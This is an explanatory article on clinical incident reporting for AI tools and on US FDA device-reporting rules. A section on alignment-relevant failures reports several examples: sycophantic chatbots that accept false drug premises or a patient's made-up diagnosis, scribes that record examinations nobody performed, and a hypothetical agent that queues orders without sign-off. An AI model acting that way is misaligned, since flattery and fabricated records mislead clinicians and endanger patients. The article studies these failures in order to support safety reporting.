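# How clinicians report errors made by AI in hospitals and clinics

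## How does incident reporting work in a hospital that uses AI?

In incident reporting, hospital staff write down what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, in a patient's care so that someone can find the cause and prevent a repeat. Hospitals took the idea from aviation and other high-risk industries. It spread after about 2000, once two national reports, *To Err Is Human* in the United States and *An Organization with a Memory* in Britain, had drawn attention to how often medical care injures people. Early hopes for it were too high. More than a decade of experience left people sceptical that reporting reduces harm by itself, according to the World Health Organization's guidance, *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020). Hospitals still use it, and every US hospital must keep a confidential reporting system, according to *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer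 from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

### The AI in clinical use

Several kinds of hospital software are called AI, and clinicians use them in very different ways. Imaging software marks suspected tumours, bleeds or fractures on scans. Risk prediction models use data in a patient's record to calculate the chance of events such as sepsis or readmission. Clinical decision support (CDS) gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, usually inside the electronic record. Some CDS uses AI, and some uses simple rules. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Chatbots answer typed questions from clinicians or patients. Agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as gathering the documents for an insurance request and submitting it, with little supervision.

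The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. But Congress has excluded a good deal of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support (CDS) software. As of June 2026, the FDA also did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, so tools that write text for clinicians have mostly reached hospitals without FDA authorization.

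Physicians in the US now routinely use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February, and 72% of those who answered the question on use had at least one AI application in their practice. The association publicized 81%, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Another 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a newer survey by the company Doximity, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that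 nearly two-thirds of US hospitals with electronic records from Epic, a large vendor, had adopted an AI scribe.

Duke Health, in North Carolina, manages more than 100 AI algorithms, some built in-house and some from vendors, according to *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation's account of a meeting on the subject. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI evaluation and governance program, warned at the meeting that patients and frontline staff may not know when AI is influencing care.

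### Four words for what goes wrong

An *adverse event* is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, whether or not anyone is at fault. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a patient who had a stroke during an angiography (an X-ray examination of the blood vessels) that the doctors had good reason to perform and performed correctly. WHO uses the term only for preventable harm. The broader definition is more practical for AI because the person filing a report can rarely tell whether anyone could have prevented the software's error.

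A *near miss* is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not, either because someone caught it or by luck. AHRQ gives the example of a nurse who brings pills to a shared room and hands them to the wrong patient, who notices the mistake and says so. WHO again uses a narrower definition, which includes only errors that never reached the patient. Under that definition, connecting the wrong unit of blood is a near miss if someone notices before the transfusion starts, but a "no harm incident" if the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible.

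The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also publishes the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions for US event reports. These separate near misses from other events at the same point as the World Health Organization (WHO) does, according to the summary in *Prevalence of Adverse Events*, by the non-profit safety organization ECRI. Two hospitals with identical errors can count different numbers of near misses if they use different definitions.

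A *hazard* is a circumstance that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The nearest term in the Common Formats is "unsafe condition", which University of Utah Health teaches to staff with the story of a medical assistant who reports unsteady chairs. Software hazards can be just as ordinary. If a laboratory renames a blood test and a prediction model stops receiving the result, every patient on the ward is at some risk even before the model makes a wrong prediction.

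The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the federal regulation on reports about devices, defines a *malfunction* as the failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Those specifications include every claim in the device's labeling. A malfunction does not have to involve a patient, and harm can occur without an obvious malfunction. For example, if an imaging tool's label claims that it finds 90 fractures in 100, a missed fracture may injure someone and still fall within the specification. The definition also excludes errors made by software that the law does not class as a device.

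### One report, from filing to feedback

In the example of the pills in the shared room, once the right patient has had them, the nurse opens the hospital's incident reporting system, typically a web form, and describes what happened. WHO's minimum for such a form consists of the patient's age and sex, the time and place, the type of incident and its outcome, the suspected causes, what staff did about it, the reporter's role, and a box for free text. The system generally records the reporter's name but keeps it confidential, though some systems are anonymous. The nurse has legal protection unless the incident involved professional misconduct or a crime.

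The report then goes to triage, where someone in the patient safety office judges how serious it is and decides whether to review it alone, open a full investigation, or pool it with similar reports to look for a pattern. The decision depends largely on how many reports come in. According to WHO, staff at one large hospital in the English Midlands file 30,000 a year, or about 80 a day, which is more than most safety offices could investigate. The report about the pills would probably be pooled, unless several like it had come from the same ward.

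When the office does investigate, it usually uses root cause analysis, in which investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and keep asking why each one happened. Suppose a nurse gave pills to the wrong patient. The investigators might find that the nurse had not scanned the patient's wristband because the scanner's battery was flat, and that nobody on the ward was responsible for charging it. The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a complex system to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through when the holes line up. His comparison shifts attention from the person who made the last mistake to earlier failures, such as the flat battery.

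The nurse's report is only a starting point for the investigation, because it is one person's opinion, perhaps formed within minutes of the event. A good investigation requires time, specialist knowledge, and independence from the people being investigated, and WHO warns that investigators often lack all three. When the equipment is an AI model, the person with the specialist knowledge may well work for the vendor.

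Someone then has to make a change, but the common ones (more training, a new guideline, a circular to staff) are weak. WHO's example of a strong one comes from concentrated potassium chloride, which killed patients around the world when staff inadvertently infused high doses. Hospitals locked it in cupboards and issued it only on special authorization. On the ward with the flat battery, the equivalent might be a drug cart that stays shut until the nurse has scanned a wristband. A hospital that buys its AI has fewer options like these. It can switch the tool off, restrict it or warn its users, but it usually cannot repair the model.

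Last, the safety office should tell the nurse what it found and did. Hospitals often skip this step, and physicians and other staff commonly cite the lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting, according to AHRQ. Charles Billings, who started NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation, thought pilots kept writing to it because they believed their reports would make flying safer and not just add to a count of failures.

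### Why a count of reports is not a rate

An incident reporting system is a form of *passive surveillance*, in which the hospital waits for someone to notice a problem and report it. In *active surveillance*, the hospital looks for problems itself, for example by observing staff at work or searching patients' charts for signs that something went wrong. Airlines do both, so flight data can show that an aircraft breached its altitude limit and the pilot's confidential report can help explain why. WHO judged in 2020 that health care did not yet have nearly as much automatically collected data. AI tools could help a little, because software can log every output it produces, but only if the hospital keeps the logs and someone reads them.

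Incident reporting is a form of passive surveillance, so it produces a count of reports but not the number of times the AI was used, which is needed to calculate a rate. Suppose staff file 12 reports about an ambient scribe in March and 24 in June, while the number of notes it drafts rises from 10,000 to 40,000. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 1.2 to 0.6 reports per thousand notes. AHRQ describes the resulting confusion, in which some institutions celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of an open culture, while others celebrate a fall because they assume that fewer things went wrong.

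Even with the denominator in hand, what the hospital has is a rate of reports, which is a different thing from a rate of errors. Roughly,

$R = N \times e \times p$

where *R* is the number of reports, *N* the number of times staff used the tool, *e* the share of uses that contain an error, and *p* the chance that someone notices a given error and reports it. Dividing *R* by *N* leaves the product of *e* and *p*. In the example that product halved between March and June. Perhaps the scribe improved. Or perhaps the staff, busier by then and more used to its mistakes, reported half as many of them; the figures would be identical. Physicians generally do not use event reporting systems, as AHRQ points out, so *p* is a particular worry for tools that mostly physicians use.

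Active surveillance measures *e* more directly. If reviewers compare 500 randomly chosen notes with recordings of the consultations and find a wrong dose in 10 of them, the error rate is about 2%, regardless of what staff reported. But the method is poor at finding rare errors. An error that occurs once in 20,000 notes has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500, whereas an alert nurse can report it on the day it happens. WHO similarly values very large collections of reports because they can reveal clusters of rare events that staff in any one place would struggle to recognize.

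### A scribe writes "daily"

Now suppose the error comes from an AI tool. A doctor tells a patient to take a drug once a week, but the ambient scribe drafts a note that reads "daily", which would be seven times the intended amount. The doctor, who is running late, skims the note and signs it. Two days later, a colleague opens the record to answer a question about a refill and notices that the dose looks wrong.

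How the colleague classifies the error depends on facts that are not in the note. If the patient has been taking the drug daily and has fallen ill, it is an adverse event. If the patient has taken an extra dose and is fine, it is a near miss by AHRQ's definition and a no harm incident by WHO's. If the prescription correctly said "weekly" and the patient never saw the note, it is a near miss by both definitions, because the error did not reach the patient. All three cases involve a hazard, because the same scribe is drafting notes for other doctors and may make the same substitution in theirs. Economou wrote that AI errors in general can recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognizes them.

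The colleague was not in the room, and a signed note may not show which words came from the AI scribe and which from the doctor. The colleague will probably assume the doctor made a slip, correct the note, and perhaps send the doctor a message. At the meeting that Healthcare Innovation covered, Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at the health system MedStar Health, said that frontline staff often run into a safety problem and attribute it to something other than the AI behind it. Even if the colleague files a report under "documentation error", it may never mention the scribe.

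Physicians do want a clear route for such problems. In the American Medical Association's survey, a designated channel for feedback when issues arise was among their top requirements for adopting an AI tool. A colleague who suspects the scribe has several routes to choose from:

- The hospital's own incident reporting system is open to staff for adverse events, near misses and hazards of every kind.
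- The vendor, meaning the company that sells the scribe, may take complaints through a feedback button or a support desk.
- The regulator, in the United States the FDA, receives reports about medical devices, though the scribe may not legally be one.
- A patient safety organization (PSO), a federally listed body that collects confidential safety reports from many providers under legal protection, could receive the case from the hospital.

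## Which AI failures do clinicians meet, and which are alignment failures?

The AI scribe that wrote "daily" for "weekly" got one detail wrong, and a colleague who knew the drug could spot it. The Alberta Medical Association describes a similar error, in which a resident dictated that a patient "denies chest pain" and the scribe wrote "reports chest pain". A clinician who notices an error like that can describe it on a form in one sentence. Other failures are harder to notice or describe, because the text reads well or because the fault shows only in a pattern across many patients.

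### Eight kinds of failure

An *omission* leaves out something that belongs in the output. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of simulated clinic visits to five digital scribes. In one recording, a pregnant patient whose baby was moving less than usual mentioned an aspirin allergy, and two of the five notes left it out. Some omissions matter much less. Stanford (2026) described an AI discharge summary that didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, and independent reviewers judged that this omission posed no risk.

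*Fabrication*, often called hallucination, is content with no basis in the conversation or the record. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had 16 specialists try two scribes on actors playing patients at a Veterans Health Administration simulation center. The specialists found invented physical examination findings, and one pointed to a note that listed the patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a tool in Taiwan for nurses' handover notes that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers forbade the model to add values and made nurses confirm every note. They still judged the risk unacceptable, and the system now displays the measured vital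 signs directly.

In *wrong attribution*, the information is real but the software assigns it to the wrong person, time or source. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports a case in which a patient described their cancer history to a cardiologist and the AI scribe recorded it as the cardiologist's advice, writing "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft note.

A risk model is *miscalibrated* when its percentages do not match how often the predicted event happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis and 40 of them develop it, the score has falsely reassured their nurses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite hospital readmission models whose calibration depended on context. Written output can also be overconfident. A neurologist in Brunner's test said that doctors often hedge between several diagnoses, but the scribes' notes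 settled on one, such as multiple sclerosis.

*Drift* is a loss of accuracy after deployment, as patients, data or practice change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model that the Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. Over time, a smaller share of the patients it flagged had the predicted outcome.

A model can also perform *worse for a subgroup* while its average performance looks fine, as researchers have found with software that reads chest X-rays. Sometimes the cause is the data the model receives. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and this error carries over to a model that uses the readings.

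A vendor may make a *silent update*, changing the software without telling its users. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of FDA-authorized radiology devices in which 44.9% had received version updates, and they warn that records only partly link versions to later adverse events. Suppose an update raises a fracture detector's threshold for marking a scan. The detector then misses faint wrist fractures that it would have marked before, and the radiologist has no reason to connect the misses with the update.

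The last type is *unwanted action by an agent*, for which the example still has to be hypothetical. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* advertises a charting tool that queues orders based on the conversation with the patient. If a patient mentions that a previous doctor wanted an MRI scan, the tool might queue one. The doctor can delete an order that is waiting for a signature, but an agent that acts on its own removes that check. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes autonomous agents already handling inpatient pharmacy work and preparing charts for infusions at Advocate Health, a large hospital group.

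Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, offer a more formal scheme for classifying errors by tools that write text. It sorts errors by stage, input or output, and then by specific type. They found 45 errors in chatbots' answers to 27 medical questions from patients, and 66 in an AI scribe's work at 11 simulated visits. Omissions were the largest category for both, making up 42% of the chatbots' errors and 83% of the scribe's. They rated a quarter of the chatbots' errors as highly significant for care, and rated the scribe's errors as either low (55%) or moderate (45%) in significance.

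The scheme gives reviewers in different hospitals a shared vocabulary for errors in text. It would help less with drift, subgroup gaps or silent updates, because a reviewer who classifies outputs one at a time cannot see them.

### How often scribes and record assistants err

Anderson and colleagues tested five AI scribes on 14 recorded visits, which averaged about 13 minutes, and scored each note against a checklist of key facts that two clinical experts had drawn up for the visit. On average, the notes left out or garbled 26.3% of the facts, and omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors. Error rates ranged from 16.7% for the best scribe to 46.1% for the worst, a free product. Without the free product, the average is about 21%. All five scribes got the same fact right only 35.8% of the time, so clinicians can infer little about one product from their experience with another.

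The average note contained three errors that the clinicians on the team thought could cause moderate to severe harm. They rated only one error in the test as potentially fatal. The doctor in the recording ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic for pneumonia with sepsis, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

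The test conditions were easier than a clinic's because the phone lay a foot from the loudspeaker in a quiet room, but harsher because nobody corrected the drafts. The team ran the test between December 2024 and February 2025, and vendors may have changed their products since.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found 2.9 errors per draft note, far fewer than the 16 or so in Anderson's test. Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Biro's team turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, had medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to two commercial scribes, then asked the residents to find the mistakes in the 44 drafts. The residents had to remember what was said to notice an omission, which a checklist would catch every time. Even so, omissions were the most common error for both products, at 83% of one's errors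 and 54% of the other's. The scribe figures in Hose and colleagues' paper match the first product exactly (66 errors, 83% omissions, 11 scripts) and the papers share authors, so the two almost certainly describe the same test and should not be counted as separate evidence.

AI scribes can make more wrong entries than omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that had video as well as audio. The scribe made errors in 46 of 2,160 data points, and 36 of these were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known".

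Rates for the same kind of error can look wildly different because researchers count different things. Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found fabricated content in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), put fabrication at 1.47%, but that is a share of 12,999 *sentences*, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one fabrication is

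$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$

or 36%, which is not far from Kornblith's figure. The two teams also tested different tasks and models, so the agreement may be partly luck. Pimenta works for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe, and a vendor would naturally prefer to quote the smaller number. Neither figure measures harm. Asgari's team judged 44% of the fabrications significant enough to affect diagnosis or management, while the errors in Kornblith's test averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7.

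The newest large figure comes from a late August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). They evaluated Epic's summaries of inpatient records at seven hospitals by splitting each summary into single factual statements and checking them with an automated detector. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinated, or about seven per summary.

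That number is uncertain. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements, and if it is wrong about the remaining 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 15%. The comparison covered only five summaries, which is too few to be confident of the 3%. Yesil Science also emphasizes that the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes, and calls this cherry-picking. That seems unfair, since Epic describes the product as one that analyzes recent data and highlights updates, and a long record contains many old notes. A more worrying finding is that regenerated summaries had the same meaning as the originals in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, although new entries in the record may explain part of the difference.

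Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, but two comparisons found more errors in discharge summaries written by AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays and found similar overall quality. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, cites that study's averages as 2.91 errors per document for the AI and 1.82 for physicians. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, also with 100 admissions, residents changed less of the AI's summaries than of the physicians', but the senior doctors who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

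The number of these errors that injure anyone is much less certain. In studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, reviewers judged a language model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%) to 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final documentation. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool.

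### What makes a failure alignment-relevant

An *alignment-relevant failure* is an output or action showing that an AI system pursues or rewards something other than what its users and patients intend. The definition excludes crashes, user errors and simple lack of capability. For example, the scribe in the cardiology clinic once misrecognized the name of a heart drug, nebivolol, and wrote in Dutch that the patient "reports no fun". This was a lack of capability, because a better speech recognizer would have got the word right.

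A rough test for an alignment failure is whether a more capable version of the same system, built and trained towards the same goal, would still fail. If the fault would remain or get worse, the goal is the more likely cause. Otherwise, the system probably lacked capability.

#### A model trained on cost

The test gives the clearest result for an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Sebin and Karaman Sebin still use this finding as their main example of a biased target.

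Spending depends on how ill a person is and how easily that person gets care. Of two patients with the same diabetes and kidney disease, one who sees specialists regularly might cost $12,000 a year, while one who struggles to get appointments might cost $8,000. A model trained to predict cost ranks the second patient lower, which is correct as a prediction of cost. Training it on more data would improve its cost predictions but wouldn't make it better at finding illness.

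The case meets the definition of an alignment failure even though the people who chose the target made the mistake and the model did what they asked. The definition concerns what the system rewards, regardless of who is to blame. A safety officer might also reasonably file the case under bias. Calling it an alignment failure is useful because people then know to fix the training target, since retraining on more of the same data would achieve nothing.

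#### A chatbot that accepts a false premise

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with whatever its user believes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, gave five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. For example, a request might ask for a note advising patients to switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen because acetaminophen is safer, when they are the same drug. The models went along with up to 100% of such requests even though they had the knowledge to see the flaw. They did better when the researchers explicitly allowed them to refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first. Further training on illogical requests also helped, and the refusal rate became nearly perfect.

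A lack of knowledge cannot explain that result. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) traces sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful, so the training rewards agreement even though the clinician wants a correct answer.

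A patient's false belief can have the same effect as a clinician's. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models on diagnosing cases in conversation with a simulated patient, whose beliefs varied in how wrong they were. In one example, the model's first diagnosis was correct, but the patient suggested "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist, and within one turn the model had switched to it. The model was Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small one from 2025, so the example does not show how the strongest current systems behave.

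Skill does seem to play some part. The same paper cites work by Christophe and colleagues in which larger models were better at resisting users' false beliefs, although models that reason at length sometimes reasoned their way into accepting them. It also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that models trained to be warmer endorsed incorrect beliefs more often. Training for warmth doesn't teach a model false medical claims, so that finding favours classifying the failure as one of alignment.

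A single agreeable answer from a chatbot may be ordinary deference rather than sycophancy, since clinicians are usually right about their own patients and a chatbot that disputed every premise would be useless. The term "sycophancy" fits better when there is evidence that the model can give the correct answer, for instance because it does so when another user asks neutrally.

#### An examination nobody performed

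*Beyond human ears* (2025) reports that AI scribes sometimes document examinations that never took place. Whether this is an alignment failure is disputed. One view is that the model lacks skill. It produces likely text, most clinic notes contain an examination, and it fails to distinguish what usually happens from what happened during the visit. The other view is that the goal is wrong, because the training or the template favors a note that looks complete over one that accurately leaves a gap.

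Ordinary visits make the problem worse because, as Brunner's specialists pointed out, doctors do not normally say their findings aloud in a form that a note could use. If a recording contains thirty seconds of silence, the audio does not show whether the doctor was listening to the patient's heart or reading the screen. If the scribe wrote "Heart sounds normal", that would be a guess, though quite often a correct one.

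An experiment could partly separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a scribe recordings that contain no examination, with an explicit option to write "not documented". If it wrote that, it already had the ability and its default setting was at fault. If it still invented findings, a lack of skill would become more likely, though a strong enough tendency to fill in every part of a note would produce the same result. The Taiwanese developers' experience is slight evidence for the second outcome, since the ban on new values did not reduce the risk enough for them to keep the function.

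Omissions are also hard to classify. Brunner's specialists rated the drafts highest for succinctness and lowest for thoroughness. We would expect such scores if training had favoured short notes, but also if the model simply lost track of facts.

For reporting purposes, it seems sensible to count a fabricated examination as *possibly* alignment-relevant. The clinician who finds one can report that the note records an examination nobody performed, without having to determine why. Requiring proof of the cause first would exclude most of the cases worth investigating.

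### Why a single case seldom gives it away

A misheard drug name is often easy to notice because it looks absurd. An output shaped by the wrong goal is harder to notice because it tends to look good, which may be what the training rewarded. For example, a note that falsely records a normal heart examination looks plausible because most patients would have had a normal result. Similarly, clinicians have little reason to check an answer that agrees with what they already thought.

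AI summaries can then repeat an error in the record, which makes it look better supported. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted AI-written notes into older patient records and had other language models summarize the records. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed from the notes into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries found ten diagnoses that had spread this way, each still worded as a possibility. The notes were synthetic, so the test cannot show how often this happens in hospitals. But a doctor who sees the same suspected diagnosis in a note and a summary may mistake them for two independent opinions.

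Generating a summary again to check it does not work well either. According to Bodanki's figures, the new summary may have a different meaning. The error may be gone from the screen by the time anyone else looks, and the clinician may dismiss it as a one-off glitch.

Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients with diabetes in a month. Its doctors examine the feet of 120, but the scribe's notes record a normal foot examination for 190. The 70 false entries read like true ones, and each doctor who notices one sees a small slip and corrects it. Only someone who compares the number of examinations recorded with the number done can see that the scribe records normal results for examinations the doctors didn't do. The cost model's fault was even harder to catch from the clinic, because no individual score was wrong as a prediction of cost. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the health of Black and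 white patients with the same score.

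## Which AI errors reach the US Food and Drug Administration?

The false foot examinations in that clinic would probably never reach the FDA. The agency's reporting rule covers only products that are legally medical devices, and most AI scribes probably are not. Even then, a hospital has to report a device only when it may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Software that looks for tumours on scans is a device, so its errors can become medical device reports (MDRs). The FDA receives more than two million MDRs a year about devices of every kind, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

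### What triggers a report

The rule, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies when the facts "reasonably" suggest that a device killed or seriously injured someone, or may have played a part in the harm. Nobody has to prove that the device was at fault. The FDA also counts harm that results from poor design, labeling or user error, so a hospital can't skip a report just because the radiologist should have caught the software's mistake.

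A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. If an AI tool misses a brain bleed and the patient is left with a weak arm, the injury is serious. A missed wrist fracture probably doesn't qualify if it heals normally after a week's delay.

A hospital legally "becomes aware" of an event when any of its medical personnel learn of it, including affiliated doctors it does not employ. So the time allowed for reporting can start before the safety office knows about the event.

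A hospital or manufacturer does not have to report a case if its information would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or risk manager, to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. The organization must keep that information on file. This exception could exclude many AI cases. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a bleed, and the radiologist says the tool made no difference, a risk manager might reasonably decide not to report the case. The radiologist could be wrong, however, because people are poor judges of how much a machine has influenced them.

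### Who must report, and by when

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets different duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centers.

| Who | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
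| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
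| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| User facility | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | January 1 |

Physicians' offices are exempt from this rule, even when they belong to a large group practice. The rule does not require a family doctor to tell anyone when software misreads a heart tracing.

Hospitals also have no duty to report a malfunction that injured nobody. If a stroke detector stops sending alerts overnight, but a doctor spots a stroke on the scan without it, the hospital does not have to report the failure. The manufacturer probably does, but only if it finds out. A phone call from the hospital would count as a complaint, which the manufacturer has to evaluate, because the FDA's definition of a complaint includes any written, electronic or oral allegation of a deficiency.

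The FDA can learn of a serious injury 44 days after a nurse does, even if the hospital and the manufacturer both meet their reporting deadlines. If the nurse learns of the injury on Monday, June 1, 2026, the hospital has until June 15 to tell the manufacturer, which then has until July 15 to tell the FDA.

The manufacturer must also investigate the event and supply whatever the hospital's report left out, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The hospital only has to supply what it can reasonably find out. This makes some sense for AI because the manufacturer can test the model and the hospital often can't, but it also leaves the investigation to the company with the most to lose from it.

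Of the rule's requirements, the five-day report comes closest to catching a fault that shows only across many patients. The FDA says a manufacturer may learn from any information, "including any trend analysis", that it needs to act. Hospitals have no equivalent duty, although they may see the pattern first.

The standard report form suits hardware better than AI. According to the eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*, a hospital must give the brand, model and lot number if it knows them, the implant date, and whether a single-use device was reprocessed. The form has no field for the prompt, the software's output or what the clinician did with it, so the reporter must put these in the event description. The FDA's downloadable files also have no field that marks a device as AI, which makes reports about AI hard to find among millions of others.

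### What clinicians can send voluntarily

Any clinician can report a problem to the FDA through MedWatch, its safety reporting program, by Form 3500 or by telephone, and patients can also report through MedWatch. The problem doesn't need to have injured anyone, so a radiologist could report a fracture detector that started missing faint fractures after an update. Hospitals can also use MedWatch for malfunctions that they aren't required to report.

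The FDA removes the reporter's name before it publishes a voluntary report. The published version also lacks the sections in a manufacturer's report that describe the manufacturer's investigation and any remedial action.

The FDA gets more active help from the Medical Product Safety Network (MedSun), which it launched in 2002. More than 300 clinical facilities in the network send reports through a secure website. The FDA (2026) published a selection of July's reports in its August newsletter. One hospital had bought over 400 vital-signs monitors and found that they left the last patient's heart rate and oxygen level on the screen. A nurse who pressed "send" could put those numbers in the next patient's chart.

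The hospital described no injury, so the rule did not require it to report. None of the reports in that newsletter mentions AI, but the vital signs problem would also affect a model that predicts sepsis from the chart, because the model would calculate the next patient's risk from someone else's heart rate.

### Which software counts as a device

All of these duties depend on the product being a device. Congress made its exclusions for administrative software, some clinical decision support (CDS) and other programs in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, CDS software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

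1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

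Under the first criterion, nearly all imaging AI remains subject to the rule. The third limits the exclusion to software for professionals, so a company can't claim it for an app that gives patients a diagnosis.

The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria, which Congress had not changed, on January 6, 2026, and reissued the guidance on January 29. The biggest revision concerned software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version, which treated such software as a device. The FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not plan to enforce the device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also deleted a passage that had treated risk scores as a reason to regulate software,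 and its examples of software it will not regulate now include some risk scores.

FDA staff went through the examples at a town hall in March, and the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), shows that small differences in what software does can determine whether the agency regulates it. The FDA will not regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software can draft a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without FDA oversight, but not if it also analyzes the scan.

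The 24-hour example reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Staff argued that this bias gets worse when a clinician has to act urgently, without time to consider other information. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert meant to bring a nurse to the bedside within minutes should count as a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The article's age is a fair criticism of the citation, but it doesn't show that the concern is wrong.

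Lawyers also interpret the new policy on single answers differently. Cooley writes that such software can be "non-device" CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger say it still fails the third criterion and the FDA is choosing not to regulate it, which matches what staff said at the town hall. If they are right, the software remains a device and its manufacturer is still legally required to report its errors, but faces little risk of enforcement if it doesn't. The FDA could also resume enforcement without a new law.

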